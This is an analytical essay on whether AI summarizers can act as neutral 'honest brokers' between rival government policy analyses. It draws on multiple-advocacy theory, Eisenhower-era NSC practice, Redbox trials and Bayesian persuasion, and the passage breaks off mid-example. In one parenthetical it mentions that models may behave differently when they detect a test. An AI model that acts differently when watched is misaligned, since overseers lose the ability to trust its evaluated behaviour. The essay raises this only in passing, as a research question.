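# AI Summarizers as Honest Brokers Between Rival Policy Analyses

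## Multiple advocacy, the custodian-manager and the AI summarizer

In multiple advocacy, advisers with different views argue them in front of a leader on roughly equal terms, while one official keeps the debate fair without joining it. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, set out this way of organizing advice in 1972 with American foreign policy in mind. He called the neutral official the "custodian-manager", or custodian for short. Later writers use the looser term "honest broker" for an adviser who presents other people's views fairly and looks after the quality of the process.

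Leaders rarely hear every argument in full. Departments and agencies (the advocates, in George's scheme) write long assessments, and somebody condenses them into a short briefing that the leader reads instead. A language-model system, or AI summarizer, can now condense several assessments into one text within minutes. Whether it can do all or part of the custodian's job depends on why George wanted a custodian.

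### The problem George addressed

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) starts from the fact that the parts of a large organization disagree over policy and its leader has to deal with that disagreement. The leader can centralize, using a strong staff near the top to do the analysis, narrow the options and discourage or neutralize disagreement lower down. George had a current example in Richard Nixon's White House, where Henry Kissinger's staff had become the focal point for reviewing alternatives. The obvious drawback is that the leader stops hearing some options and objections.

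The leader can also let the departments bargain. Political scientists of the time called this bureaucratic politics, and Charles Lindblom, who thought better of it than most, called a broad version of it "partisan mutual adjustment". Bargaining leaves plenty of room for different views. But George, quoting the defence analyst Henry Rowen, noted that departments differ widely in bargaining power and that the powerful ones are not necessarily well informed. The strongest department therefore tends to win whether or not it has the best case.

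According to a study by the political scientist I. M. Destler, which George cites, only the Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialized in them. Yet the question never reached the president, because neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the bureaucratic consequences of recommending a change. Nixon eventually renounced the weapons, and Destler gave much of the credit to the formal studies that the White House had begun to demand from the departments. The case counts against bargaining and somewhat in favour of centralized management, which may be why George wanted to keep part of each.

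He described multiple advocacy as a "mixed system" in which the centre manages the debate and the departments supply the arguments. If no department will argue for an option worth hearing, the centre finds someone who will, from outside the organization if necessary.

The system needs advocates with comparable resources, a leader who takes part, and enough time for debate. George counted as resources not only staff and expertise but also access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and the ability to find allies in Congress or the press. Without such parity, according to Pfiffner (2005) in *Presidential Decision Making*, differing views among the staff do not guarantee that the president gets a proper presentation of the alternatives. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey, for example, held high office but lacked the standing to make his dissent effective. In February 1965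 he reportedly made a last attempt to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam. The White House received his views coldly and shut him out of its inner councils for months, according to a former Air Force undersecretary whom George cites.

The leader's role is to listen and then choose. Pfiffner quotes Dwight Eisenhower as saying that he knew only one way to be sure he had done his best, which was to get everyone with some responsibility for the matter in front of him "and listen to them debate". The hardest condition to meet is having enough time for that debate. George conceded that crises strain multiple advocacy just when a leader most needs it.

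He also acknowledged that he had little evidence. His cases were all decisions about commitment, intervention or escalation abroad, and the laboratory work was suggestive at best. One experiment used three Harvard business students in each of 58 simulated capital-budgeting committees that decided by unanimity or by majority vote. George pointed out that it did not test the rule that matters most in government, in which a chief executive decides after hearing the argument. Advocates can also debate well with poor information. George thought they argued unusually well in 1954, when Eisenhower considered intervening in Indochina, but that none of them had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. A faithful summary of papers like those, whether written by a person or a machine, would still rest on poor information.

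### What the custodian does and what the custodian must refuse

George wanted one named official to answer for all this: the president's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, now usually called the national security advisor. This official runs the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the body in which the president meets the senior foreign-policy and defence officials. In a book of 1980 George broke the custodian's job into six tasks, which Burke, in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, reports. The custodian is to:

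1. balance the resources of the actors in the policy-making system;
2. strengthen the weaker advocates;
3. bring in new advisers to argue for unpopular options;
4. set up new channels of information, so that neither the president nor the other advisers depend on a single one;
5. arrange, when necessary, for independent evaluation of the options and of the premises behind them;
6. watch the process for dangerous malfunctions, and correct them.

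The list of the custodian's tasks does not include writing a summary. Most of the tasks require the custodian to act on people and institutions before there is a text to summarize. The Dominican crisis of 1965 illustrates the need for separate channels of information. According to George, Washington made no conscious attempt to develop an alternative source on events there until April 29, after it had decided to intervene openly.

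In the 1972 article, George named four jobs that the custodian must not combine with the role: policy adviser to the president, public spokesman for existing policies, "watch-dog" of the president's personal power stakes, and implementer of decisions already taken. He argued that combining them invites role conflicts that undermine the custodian's work. For example, an official who wants a particular option to win has a reason to understate the case for its rivals. One who has publicly defended a policy is badly placed to tell the president that it is failing, and one who is carrying it out would be reporting on his own performance.

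This strict rule leaves the custodian rather weak. Destler (1972), in *Multiple Advocacy*, immediately objected that George had defined the role carefully but paid very little attention to where the custodian would get the leverage to perform it.

### Cutler's Planning Board

The nearest thing to a custodian in practice predates the theory. Under Harry Truman, the NSC had a small staff, largely on loan from the departments. Burke recounts that departments increasingly sent their drafts straight to the Council without coordination, which led to clashes and delays in its meetings. Eisenhower asked Robert Cutler, a Boston banker, to repair the system. In 1953 the White House announced a new NSC Planning Board, chaired by Cutler and including officials from the departments and agencies represented on the Council. The White House also named seven outside consultants, and Eisenhower asked for each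 one's own view rather than a collective one.

The Board sought agreement and had to pass any disagreement it could not resolve up to the Council. Officials called these disagreements "policy splits". Cutler's recommendations to Eisenhower of March 1953 gave each member the right to have any disagreement of his department included in a report to the Council "in his own words". This meant that the dissenter, rather than whoever drafted the paper, described the dissent (a judgment that contradicts the main line of the other advocates). Cutler also wrote that honest views in substantial conflict, if the Board could not fairly resolve them, "may never be suppressed or compromised". Burke treats this as the foundation of the honest broker's role.

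Cutler's *Intelligence as Foundation for Policy* later described the full procedure using an imaginary country, Ruritania. The Board begins with an intelligence estimate and a factual study from the responsible departments, and it questions a senior official about them. A department or committee then drafts a policy, which the Board criticizes and revises over as many meetings as it takes. If sharp differences remain, the paper states the opposing views, "perhaps in parallel columns". Council members receive it at least ten days before they meet, which leaves time for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to comment in writing on the exact text. Cutler called this the ideal and said practice often came near it. He was not a disinterested witness, since he had presided at 504 of the Board's meetings, but surviving papers partly support him. His *Draft Briefing Note for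 364th NSC Meeting*, for instance, reserves the last of three parts of the discussion for five economic paragraphs on which the Board had split.

In 1957, the administration was rewriting its Korea policy and had to decide whether to equip American forces there with weapons that could fire both conventional and nuclear rounds. The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs favored the weapons. The State Department wanted to wait until the secretaries of State and Defense had determined that "publishable evidence" established Communist violations of the armistice serious enough to warrant the step. In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Cutler)*, Cutler pressed an official at the Defense Department for a list of violations that the department had promised State but not delivered. He wanted the two secretaries to discuss it before the Council met,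 since otherwise "we shall possibly be wasting the President's time".

According to the same memorandum, the Bureau of the Budget had proposed a compromise of bringing in at once whatever the armistice permitted, and the rest when publishable evidence was at hand. The Bureau agreed to withdraw it because it would "fuzz-up" a clear and serious split, and because its first half might seem to permit the cuts in South Korean divisions that the draft had packaged with the new weapons. One can read this as the Board keeping a real disagreement clear for the president, but also as the Board removing an option he might have liked. The Board was a broker with good rules and no policy of its own to promote, but it was still choosing what went into the paper.

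Eisenhower himself complained that meetings dwelt too much on the text and too little on the issue. Cutler wrote back that the president saw only the end result, often with many views still unresolved, but that the greater value lay in the interagency effort of preparing it.

Burke thinks that honest brokerage led to better decisions. He and Fred Greenstein found it in Eisenhower's Indochina decision of 1954 but not in Lyndon Johnson's escalation in Vietnam in 1965. In two sets of case studies by other scholars, of nineteen and ten cases, the decisions with the fewest symptoms of defective decision-making came from Eisenhower's presidency. These samples are small, and the broker's effect is hard to separate from that of a president who had spent his career working with military staffs. While Eisenhower was in office, a Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson charged that the machinery was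 slow and prone to lowest-common-denominator compromise. The own-words rule was supposed to prevent such compromise. If the charge was fair, giving departments the right to dissent in writing was not enough to make them use it.

### Bundy and the honest broker

John F. Kennedy found the Eisenhower system cumbersome. He and his national security advisor, McGeorge Bundy, abolished the Planning Board, and Bundy's staff began to write policy themselves. After the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the staff also received diplomatic cables and other reports directly through the new White House Situation Room. This freed them from depending on what the departments chose to forward, and it put far more control in one office.

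Bundy argued for policies while he managed the process. On the secret recordings of the Cuban missile crisis, as Burke describes them, he largely voices his own opinions and does little to test the weak points of options or draw out views that nobody was putting forward. In his memoranda to Johnson on Vietnam, he urged a fuller look at the options and sometimes slanted the case towards the ones he preferred. His role in other episodes is less clear. He intervened against a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, and George noted that in one account he was guarding the president's freedom to choose, while in others he was a concealed opponent of the plan who had waited for his moment. The reporters' disagreement illustrates George's worry. When the same person argues and referees, outsiders cannot tell which he is doing, and the departments presumably had the same difficulty.

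Later advisors did not return to Cutler's practice of withholding his own views. Brent Scowcroft, who held the post under two presidents, told Burke that an advisor must first convince the members of the NSC that their views will reach the president honestly. After that, he said, they expect the advisor to present his own views too, without disadvantaging theirs. Pfiffner agrees that a neutral broker may give advice, as long as it does not unfairly subvert others' judgment. George's stricter rule is safer, but every advisor since Eisenhower's day has broken it in some way.

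Burke observes that no advisor, even under Eisenhower, ever took on all six of George's tasks. His working definition reduces them to two elements: concern for the fair and balanced representation of views at the various points of deliberation, and attention to the quality of the organization and process in which deliberation happens. The first applies most directly to an AI summarizer, because its output represents what other people have argued.

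### How an AI summarizer turns several papers into one

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of writing, then to follow instructions and give answers that human or automated raters score highly. To get a briefing, an operator gives the model the assessments and an instruction, such as to condense them to one page for a minister. The model computes the probability of each possible next token based on the assessments, the instruction and the text it has produced so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the briefing is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so two runs on the same assessments can produce different briefings.

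Many recent models generate working notes before the final text, and a designer can add stages, such as a first pass that lists each agency's claims. If the papers are too long for the model to take in at once, the software may split them into pieces, have the model summarize each piece, and then have it summarize the summaries. Alternatively, a search step may select the passages that look relevant and pass on only those. If an early pass drops a caveat, later passes can't recover it unless the software goes back to the originals.

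The basic process has no separate component that weighs one claim against another. Still, a briefing could come out differently in several respects, and the Korea dispute of 1957 can serve as an example. Suppose an operator gave a summarizer the papers from Defense and State and asked for a single page.

A summarizer has to cut most of the content, so the first concern is what it keeps. State's position depended on one condition, that the evidence of violations could be published. If the briefing omits that condition, State seems merely hesitant. An omission in this sense is any missing claim, caveat or dissent that bears on the decision. Omission can be measured by coverage, the share of an advocate's decision-relevant claims that appear in the briefing.

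Merging is harder to spot. Papers on one subject overlap, and a summarizer saves space by combining statements that look alike. It might write that the departments support modernizing American forces, with the timing left to the two secretaries. Both parts have some basis in the papers, but the sentence omits the disagreement and comes close to the Budget compromise that the Planning Board had removed to keep that disagreement visible.

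A briefing that includes both positions still has to put one first. If it opens with the Defense view and adds State's as a reservation, Defense's view becomes the main position and State's the exception. Reversing the order shifts the burden of argument to Defense. Wording matters too. "Modernizing" the forces and "introducing nuclear weapons into Korea" can describe the same measure, but few readers would react to them the same way. Psychologists use the term "framing" for choices of order, emphasis and wording that change how a reader interprets the same facts.

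An AI summarizer can also misstate how confident an agency is. If an agency wrote that violations had probably occurred, the briefing may say that they "have occurred" or that they "may have occurred". The summarizer generates hedging words token by token, like any other words, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match the strength of the evidence or even the original hedge. When two agencies have different degrees of confidence, using a single adverb for both misreports at least one of them.

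Human drafters face all of these choices, as Cutler's Board did, but the Board also had a rule about who got to word a disagreement. By default, a summarizer rewrites everything, including the dissents. An operator can change that by instructing it to put opposing views in parallel columns, or by using ordinary software to copy each department's dissent word for word next to the generated text. But somebody has to decide to do so, and the person who writes the instruction gains some of the power that Cutler had over the paper.

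In 1957, the State Department also had a representative present who could read the draft, object to a sentence and insist on his own wording. A department whose assessment goes into an AI summarizer cannot do this unless someone shows it the briefing before the leader reads it.

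## The case for letting an AI system broker rival analyses

George barred the custodian from four other jobs because each would give the official a reason to bias the debate, but human advisors kept taking those jobs on. An AI summarizer starts with none of them. It has no career to advance and no department whose budget depends on the outcome, it has never defended the existing policy in public, and it does not meet privately with the president, where it could add its own opinion. On this view, an AI summarizer can follow the strict rule that Bundy and his successors could not.

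An official who condenses six papers overnight will skim some of them, may favor a paper from colleagues she trusts, and will probably keep no record of what she cut. An AI summarizer can process every paper in full, apply the same template to each, finish in minutes and leave a log that others can inspect. A small department with few allies would get the same treatment as the Defense Department, at least at the summary stage.

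The argument is even stronger if nobody assumes the first draft is right. An AI system can redraft in almost no time, so every department could see the briefing, object to a sentence and get a new version within the hour. Cutler's Planning Board needed repeated meetings to do the same.

### Having no interest and having no bias

An interest is a stake in which option wins, while a bias is a systematic tilt in the output, whatever its cause. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high is biased even though it has no stake in anybody's weight. An AI system with no departmental interest lacks one important cause of bias, but its training text, the preferences of the raters who scored its answers, and the operator's instruction can still bias it.

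Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) that language models can be "biased and narrowly focused", which he called the "rabbit hole" problem. He was talking about the models of 2024, which have since been superseded, but similar complaints have continued. In February 2026 a coalition of more than 30 civic groups asked the Office of Management and Budget to remove Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from federal agencies. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the coalition alleged "persistent and escalating failures related to accuracy, neutrality, and safety". These groups were campaigning for Grok's removal, and their letter does not measure how it summarizes policy papers.

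The companies that build the models also have policy interests. Early in 2026 Anthropic declined to lift restrictions that kept its tools out of domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Secretary designated its products a supply-chain risk, as Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) recounts, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. If two departments disagreed over surveillance with AI and an operator gave their papers to a summarizer, Anthropic would have a known position on the question and a rival vendor would have a contract to gain. That doesn't mean either company's model would slant the briefing, but a summarizer with "no department to protect" can still come from a company with a stake in the dispute.

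A bias without an interest behind it does have one advantage, which may be the best single argument for the machine. It is easier to catch. Nobody could have asked Bundy to write the same memorandum on Vietnam a hundred times with the departments' names switched. An operator can ask a model to do exactly that, and the model has no reason to behave better because somebody is watching for favouritism towards the Pentagon. (Whether models behave differently when they detect a test is a real question in AI safety, but it is a separate one from loyalty to a department.)

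### Reading every submission

Whether a summarizer receives every paper in full depends on its design. The best-documented official tool is Redbox, which British officials built to search government papers and condense them quickly into briefings, according to BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* describes an early version that retrieved the chunks of text that seemed relevant to the user's question and gave only those to the language model, Claude.

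In July 2024, researchers at Global Government Forum tested Redbox on interviews they had conducted with ten people about AI in the British government and had already analysed themselves. For the *Digital Leaders Study 2024* (2024), they asked Redbox for an executive summary of all ten interviews, but its first answer apparently drew on only six. The summary agreed with much of their own analysis, so a reader who saw only the summary would have had no reason to suspect that any interviews were missing. The researchers noticed because Redbox listed its sources.

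They then asked for observations under seven headings from a government framework for managing change. Redbox reported that the interviewees had not explicitly discussed leadership, collaboration or people, although the interviewers had asked about each in almost every interview. When they asked for a 500-word submission to a minister, Redbox produced a "fairly coherent" one that gave prominence to the cost of satellite launches, which had come up only in passing.

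This was one informal trial with a 2024 system. The testers thought the quality was generally high, and the government team behind Redbox told them that it had improved since. Recent models accept much longer inputs, so a designer with ten papers can usually supply all ten in full. That solves the problem of the four missing transcripts but doesn't by itself solve the problem of the satellites, because a model that has received every page still has to choose what to put on a single page. How well current models choose has to be measured.

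### One template for everybody

A fixed template protects a weak department against arbitrary neglect. If every option gets a hundred words, a general who lobbies in person cannot get three hundred for the Army. But somebody has to design the template, and the same boxes do not suit every argument. In the Korea dispute of 1957, a form with spaces for cost, timetable and military effect would have suited the Defense Department's paper, but it would have had no obvious place for the condition about publishable evidence on which State's case rested. George wanted the custodian to strengthen weaker advocates, which requires deliberately treating advocates unequally.

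The wording of a request can also change the result more than the person making it expects. When Global Government Forum asked Redbox for the greatest frustrations of "interviewee 2", the answer was that the text contained none. A slightly different question produced two. An honest official might stop at the first answer and leave the frustrations out, while a less honest one could keep rewording the instruction until the briefing came out as he liked, which is easier when redrafting takes little effort.

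### Minutes instead of days

More figures support the claim about speed than any other. A British ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* reports that tests with 282 Redbox users suggested time savings for 89% of them. Among the 269 who named the task they used it for most, the median saving on that task was two hours a week. Minute, a transcription tool, saved an hour in writing up a 60-minute meeting.

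Consult, a third British tool, comes closer to a broker's work because it condenses many people's responses to a public consultation. The government runs about 500 consultations a year, and its technology department said the tool could save around 75,000 days of analysis across them, UKAuthority reported. Officials check the themes that Consult assigns, taking a median of 23 seconds per response, according to the ministerial answer. The minister offered this as evidence of efficiency, but it also raises the question of how careful the checks are. All these figures measure time, so they don't show whether a summary left out an important objection.

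Saving time is still valuable, especially in the crises that worried George. A leader with one evening could use a summarizer to condense both sides' analyses to a page, then spend the evening hearing the two sides argue.

Whether that happens depends on how the organization uses the hours it saves. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, notes that an analyst can now receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination between agencies. The article argues that leaders should reduce this delay by redesigning the workflow. But coordination also matters for multiple advocacy, because it is when another agency can say that the draft is wrong, and a hurried office will be tempted to skip it.

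In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military nearly acted on a false report produced with AI, according to CNN's account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. An analyst with Special Operations Command Pacific used a chatbot to examine information about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and officers who received it took it for ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

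CNN relied on anonymous sources and could not establish which chatbot the analyst had used. The case did not involve brokerage, since there was no rival assessment to condense. It is still relevant to the value of a uniform template, because the standard format made a bad claim look like every other report, while a clumsier document might have warned readers.

### A log, if somebody keeps it

An AI system can store the papers it received, the instruction, each draft and the final text. An official who cuts six papers down to one overnight could not reconstruct her choices as completely. This log is a clear advantage, though it is harder to say how much it explains about an omission.

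Keeping it is an administrative decision, however, and the American rules are open to interpretation. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives has told agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them in making decisions, but each agency judges when material created for personal convenience has become an official record. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a briefing on how it retains staff members' chatbot prompts and the responses. They argued that the Presidential Records Act covers both for Trump and his staff.

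### How far governments have gone

The oldest of the American tools is OSIRIS, which the CIA's Open Source Enterprise developed for all the intelligence agencies. When the CIA announced OSIRIS in 2023, the agency did not plan to give policymakers access, according to The Millennial Source's *The CIA has a new AI tool similar to ChatGPT* (2023). Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across 18 agencies were using it by May 2024. It wrote annotated summaries of unclassified public or commercially available material, and analysts could question it through a chatbot. OSIRIS was built to condense news, broadcasts and data rather than the CIA's and the State Department's interpretations of them.

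In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. Defense One covered the same speech but does not make that claim. Neither account identifies the report's subject or readers, and a routine digest of shipping news would be a much smaller step than an estimate of a foreign leader's intentions.

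Ellis also announced AI "co-workers" for the agency's analysts and predicted, Semafor reports, that all its analytic platforms would have them within two years. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said, "but it will help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. Key judgments are the short conclusions at the front of an assessment, and a busy reader may read only those. Drafting them is closer to thinking than Ellis suggested, though it is still work inside one agency on that agency's own view.

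Other official users work further from intelligence. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), about 1.5 million Pentagon workers use a system called GenAI.mil, and officials there have boasted of generating reports to Congress with AI. British departments were more cautious about what their tool was for. The official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Redbox*, states that the tool is not integrated into decision-making and that users are responsible for their prompts. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) ran its own version, which DBT's *Redbox* recommended for condensing long policy documents, reports and briefings, with a human in the loop. The central Redbox closed in December 2025, and DBT has continued with a successor called DBT Assist.

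American policy now pushes for more use of AI in national security. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum by Joe Biden. He gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to revise procurement so they could quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. He required the systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and left commanders and agency heads accountable for their use. He also forbade the national security agencies to use AI to "embed ideological bias".

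The memorandum does not cover briefing leaders or dissent, and its general rules fit the broker's job badly. A briefing that dropped the State Department's condition in 1957 would have favoured the Defense Department without being ideological in any ordinary sense. Steerability, which the memorandum defines as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives, is as useful to a chief of staff who wants one department to lose as it is for representing every department fairly.

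*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* presents two former officials' assessments of the policy. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, notes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and he welcomes the testing methods and test range the memorandum provides for. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability provisions. A department that expects to lose an argument might likewise distrust a summarizer run by the White House.

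As of October 2026, no public source appears to show an AI system summarizing agencies' rival views for a head of government, though classified use is possible. The Cipher Brief mentions AI-generated products that reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but it does so in a discussion of imagery analysis and gives no example of agencies disagreeing.

The nearest reported case is Trump's use of Grok in December 2025. According to press reports that Raskin and Garcia cite in their letter, he spent hours in the Oval Office with Musk, talking to Grok, and reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. If the reports are right, Grok was giving its own answer to a question on which the State Department and the CIA presumably had views. That made it another advocate rather than a broker, with unusually direct access to the president.

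### The Habermas Machine

The best experimental evidence that AI can mediate disagreement comes from experiments with ordinary citizens. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker, Jarrett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It used a version of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so its results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but its design is still instructive.

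Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One model generated many candidate group statements, and a second predicted from each member's opinion how that person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule and showed the group the winning statement. Members then wrote critiques, which the system used to produce revised statements.

The study involved 5,734 participants. When some of them acted as mediators and wrote statements for their groups, members preferred the machine's version 56% of the time, a modest margin over amateurs with no training in mediation. Groups were also less divided afterwards, but the researchers did not find this effect when people simply exchanged opinions. They obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British residents.

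The researchers compared the texts by converting them into numbers that represent their meaning, and found that the revised statements incorporated critiques from members in the minority. Support for the majority position still rose. A critic could say that the system had found a gentler way to win dissenters over, while a defender could say that the dissenters had finally read a version of the majority view that took them seriously. The average shift in opinion doesn't show which explanation is right.

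The critique round is the most attractive part for a custodian because the people whose views the system condensed could see the result and object, much as the State Department's representative on the Planning Board could in 1957. A summarizer that sends its briefing straight to the leader omits this step.

The Habermas Machine, however, searched for a statement that the group would endorse. A leader in multiple advocacy needs to see the choice that the advocates could not settle among themselves, and a statement they can all sign is likely to conceal it. The compromise on Korea that the Budget Bureau withdrew in 1957 might have scored very well by that standard. Both departments could have accepted it briefly, and Eisenhower might never have seen what they disagreed about.

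Designers could adapt the same system to draft a separate account of each department's position and ask only that department whether the account was right, instead of predicting whether everyone would accept one statement. State and Defense would each approve the paragraph on its own position, and neither would have to endorse the whole page. This would come close to Cutler's rule that a dissenter describes his dissent in his own words, although the machine would write the first draft. Tessler and colleagues did not test this approach, so their 56% figure does not show how well it would work.

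## The case that a single summarizer re-centralizes influence

George wanted rival advocates to reach the leader because a strong central staff filters out too much. An AI summarizer that condenses all their papers into one briefing can bring that filter back. The departments still disagree, but the leader learns about the disagreement from a single text, so influence is re-centralized in whoever controls that text. This can happen even if the AI system has no stake in the outcome and every sentence in the briefing is true.

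### Conclusions in place of evidence

Suppose an agency has a blurred satellite photograph, one informant and a customs record, and concludes from them that a building is probably a weapons site. If it forwards only the conclusion, the next office can accept or reject it but can't tell how much the conclusion depends on the informant. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958). Whoever holds the evidence can see its weaknesses, but everyone further up has to trust that person's judgment, so the people who pass on conclusions in place of evidence gain influence.

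No government can avoid this, since a president cannot examine every photograph. In multiple advocacy, however, it happens in several departments at once, and rivals who know some of the same evidence can challenge each other's conclusions in front of the leader. A single summarizer then repeats the process on every department's paper, and unless the departments see the briefing before the leader does, nobody can challenge it.

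The theory is plausible, but *An Empirical Assessment of the Influence of March and Simon's Organizations* examined how later authors used the book and found few attempts to test its claims empirically.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments on how people pass on forecasts. Graeber, an economist at Harvard Business School, and his co-authors had some participants listen to recorded forecasts and retell them. Others heard either the original recordings or the retellings and then reported their beliefs, with an incentive to be accurate. Retelling lost much more of the information about a forecast's reliability than of the forecast itself, so reliable and unreliable forecasts ended up influencing listeners about equally. This happened because reliability didn't come to mind as people retold the forecasts, not because they had decided it was unimportant, and targeted reminders could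 overcome the problem.

A language model works with the text of the papers as it generates the briefing, so it need not have this weakness, and an operator can include the reminder in its instructions. Chains of AI programs may have a similar problem. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) cites early work suggesting that a warning about uncertainty can become stronger, weaker or distorted, depending on which program receives it and how the system weights each contribution. It also finds even less evidence on how institutions use such warnings than on how individuals do.

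### Why a summary cannot beat its sources

A busy leader may well learn more from a one-page summary than from six papers she has no time to read. But the summary can't serve her better than the papers would if she had unlimited time. The statistician David Blackwell formalized this intuition.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used "experiment" for any observation whose result depends at least partly on the true state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, the decision maker can achieve with the first anything she could achieve with the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the second result from the first, using nothing else except perhaps random choices. This is because a person with the first result can run that procedure herself and act on the output, so having the first can never leave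 her worse off.

He also proved the converse for two possible states of the world, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the comparison. QuantEcon's tutorial *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the general result in economists' terms: every decision maker who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability can expect to do at least as well with the more informative signal.

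A briefing generated only from the agencies' papers fits this description. The software combines the papers with some random choices of wording, so anyone who has the papers could produce the briefing. The papers can't be reconstructed from it, and its value is that it saves readers' attention.

A real language model also has information from its training, so it can add a relevant fact that no agency mentioned. The theorem then no longer limits the briefing to what the papers contain. The addition may be useful, but the system is now adding its own claims to a text that the leader takes for the agencies' views, which makes it another, undisclosed advocate.

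Blackwell's ranking also leaves many pairs of experiments unranked, because each is better for some decisions. Two one-page briefings on the same papers will often be unranked in this way. In the Korea dispute of 1957, a page that gave the costs but left out the condition about publishable evidence would have helped Eisenhower set a budget, while a page that did the reverse would have helped him decide when to bring in the new weapons. Whoever decides what to keep therefore also decides which questions the leader will be able to answer well.

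### Steering a decision with true statements

A rule against lying does not remove this power. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

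The judge knows that 70 of every 100 defendants are innocent, so without an investigation she acquits everybody. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge works out that a defendant in this group of 60 has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, all of whom are innocent.

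The judge reasons correctly. Her average belief in guilt across the 100 cases is still 30%, which is all that the rules of probability require. The prosecutor has arranged the evidence so that as many cases as possible just reach her threshold. She is right in 70 cases, correctly convicting 30 defendants and acquitting 40. She would also have been right in 70 if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the evidence.

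This model describes a standing instruction to a summarizer better than it describes a single memorandum. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result once he has it, whereas an official writing a memorandum can read the papers and then leave out the awkward ones. An operator who writes the instruction before the papers arrive, and doesn't change it afterwards, is in much the same position as the prosecutor.

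For example, a chief of staff who favours strikes on suspected weapons sites might instruct the system to open with "weapons activity cannot be excluded" unless every agency has excluded it. The summarizer could follow that rule and produce a true headline every time. If the president initially sees a 30% chance of weapons at each site and orders a strike once that chance reaches 50%, the most effective rule of this kind would lead to strikes on 60 out of 100 sites, and 30 of those 60 would be harmless.

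A real operator couldn't adjust the rate of false alarms so precisely, because he doesn't know the truth either and can only make the agencies' information less precise. The leader can also defend herself by demanding stronger evidence. If the judge required a 75% probability of guilt, the prosecutor could convict at most 40 defendants, 30 guilty and 10 innocent. This reduces his gain but doesn't remove it. Robertson extended the model to a judge who minds wrongful convictions more than wrongful acquittals, and found that the prosecutor gains even when the judge's loss aversion is extreme, provided that he doesn't underestimate it.

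The prosecutor may not need to know the judge's starting beliefs, either. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants, and works out which investigations are best given that limited knowledge. An operator who knew only how often a president had approved similar proposals would face a comparable problem.

How much the sender can gain also depends on the kind of decision. According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, the sender can gain if the receiver would not already take the action he wants and if a small change in her beliefs would not change what she does. A yes-or-no decision on a strike meets both conditions if the president is inclined to say no. The sender would have less to gain if the president were setting a budget that rose in proportion to her estimate of the threat.

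All this assumes that the leader knows which rule produced the summary she is reading. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm decides how much to invest after reading a central bank's report, without knowing whether a political leader dictated it. A president reading an AI briefing would face similar uncertainty if her staff could change the AI's instructions overnight.

### Two of three agencies

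A briefing can also reverse a decision by accident. Suppose Agencies A and C report that a building is a weapons site, and Agency B reports that it is not. A and C rely on the same source, which is right 70% of the time whether or not there are weapons. B has an independent source that is right 80% of the time. The leader starts with a 50% probability that the building is a weapons site and will act if that probability ends up above 50%.

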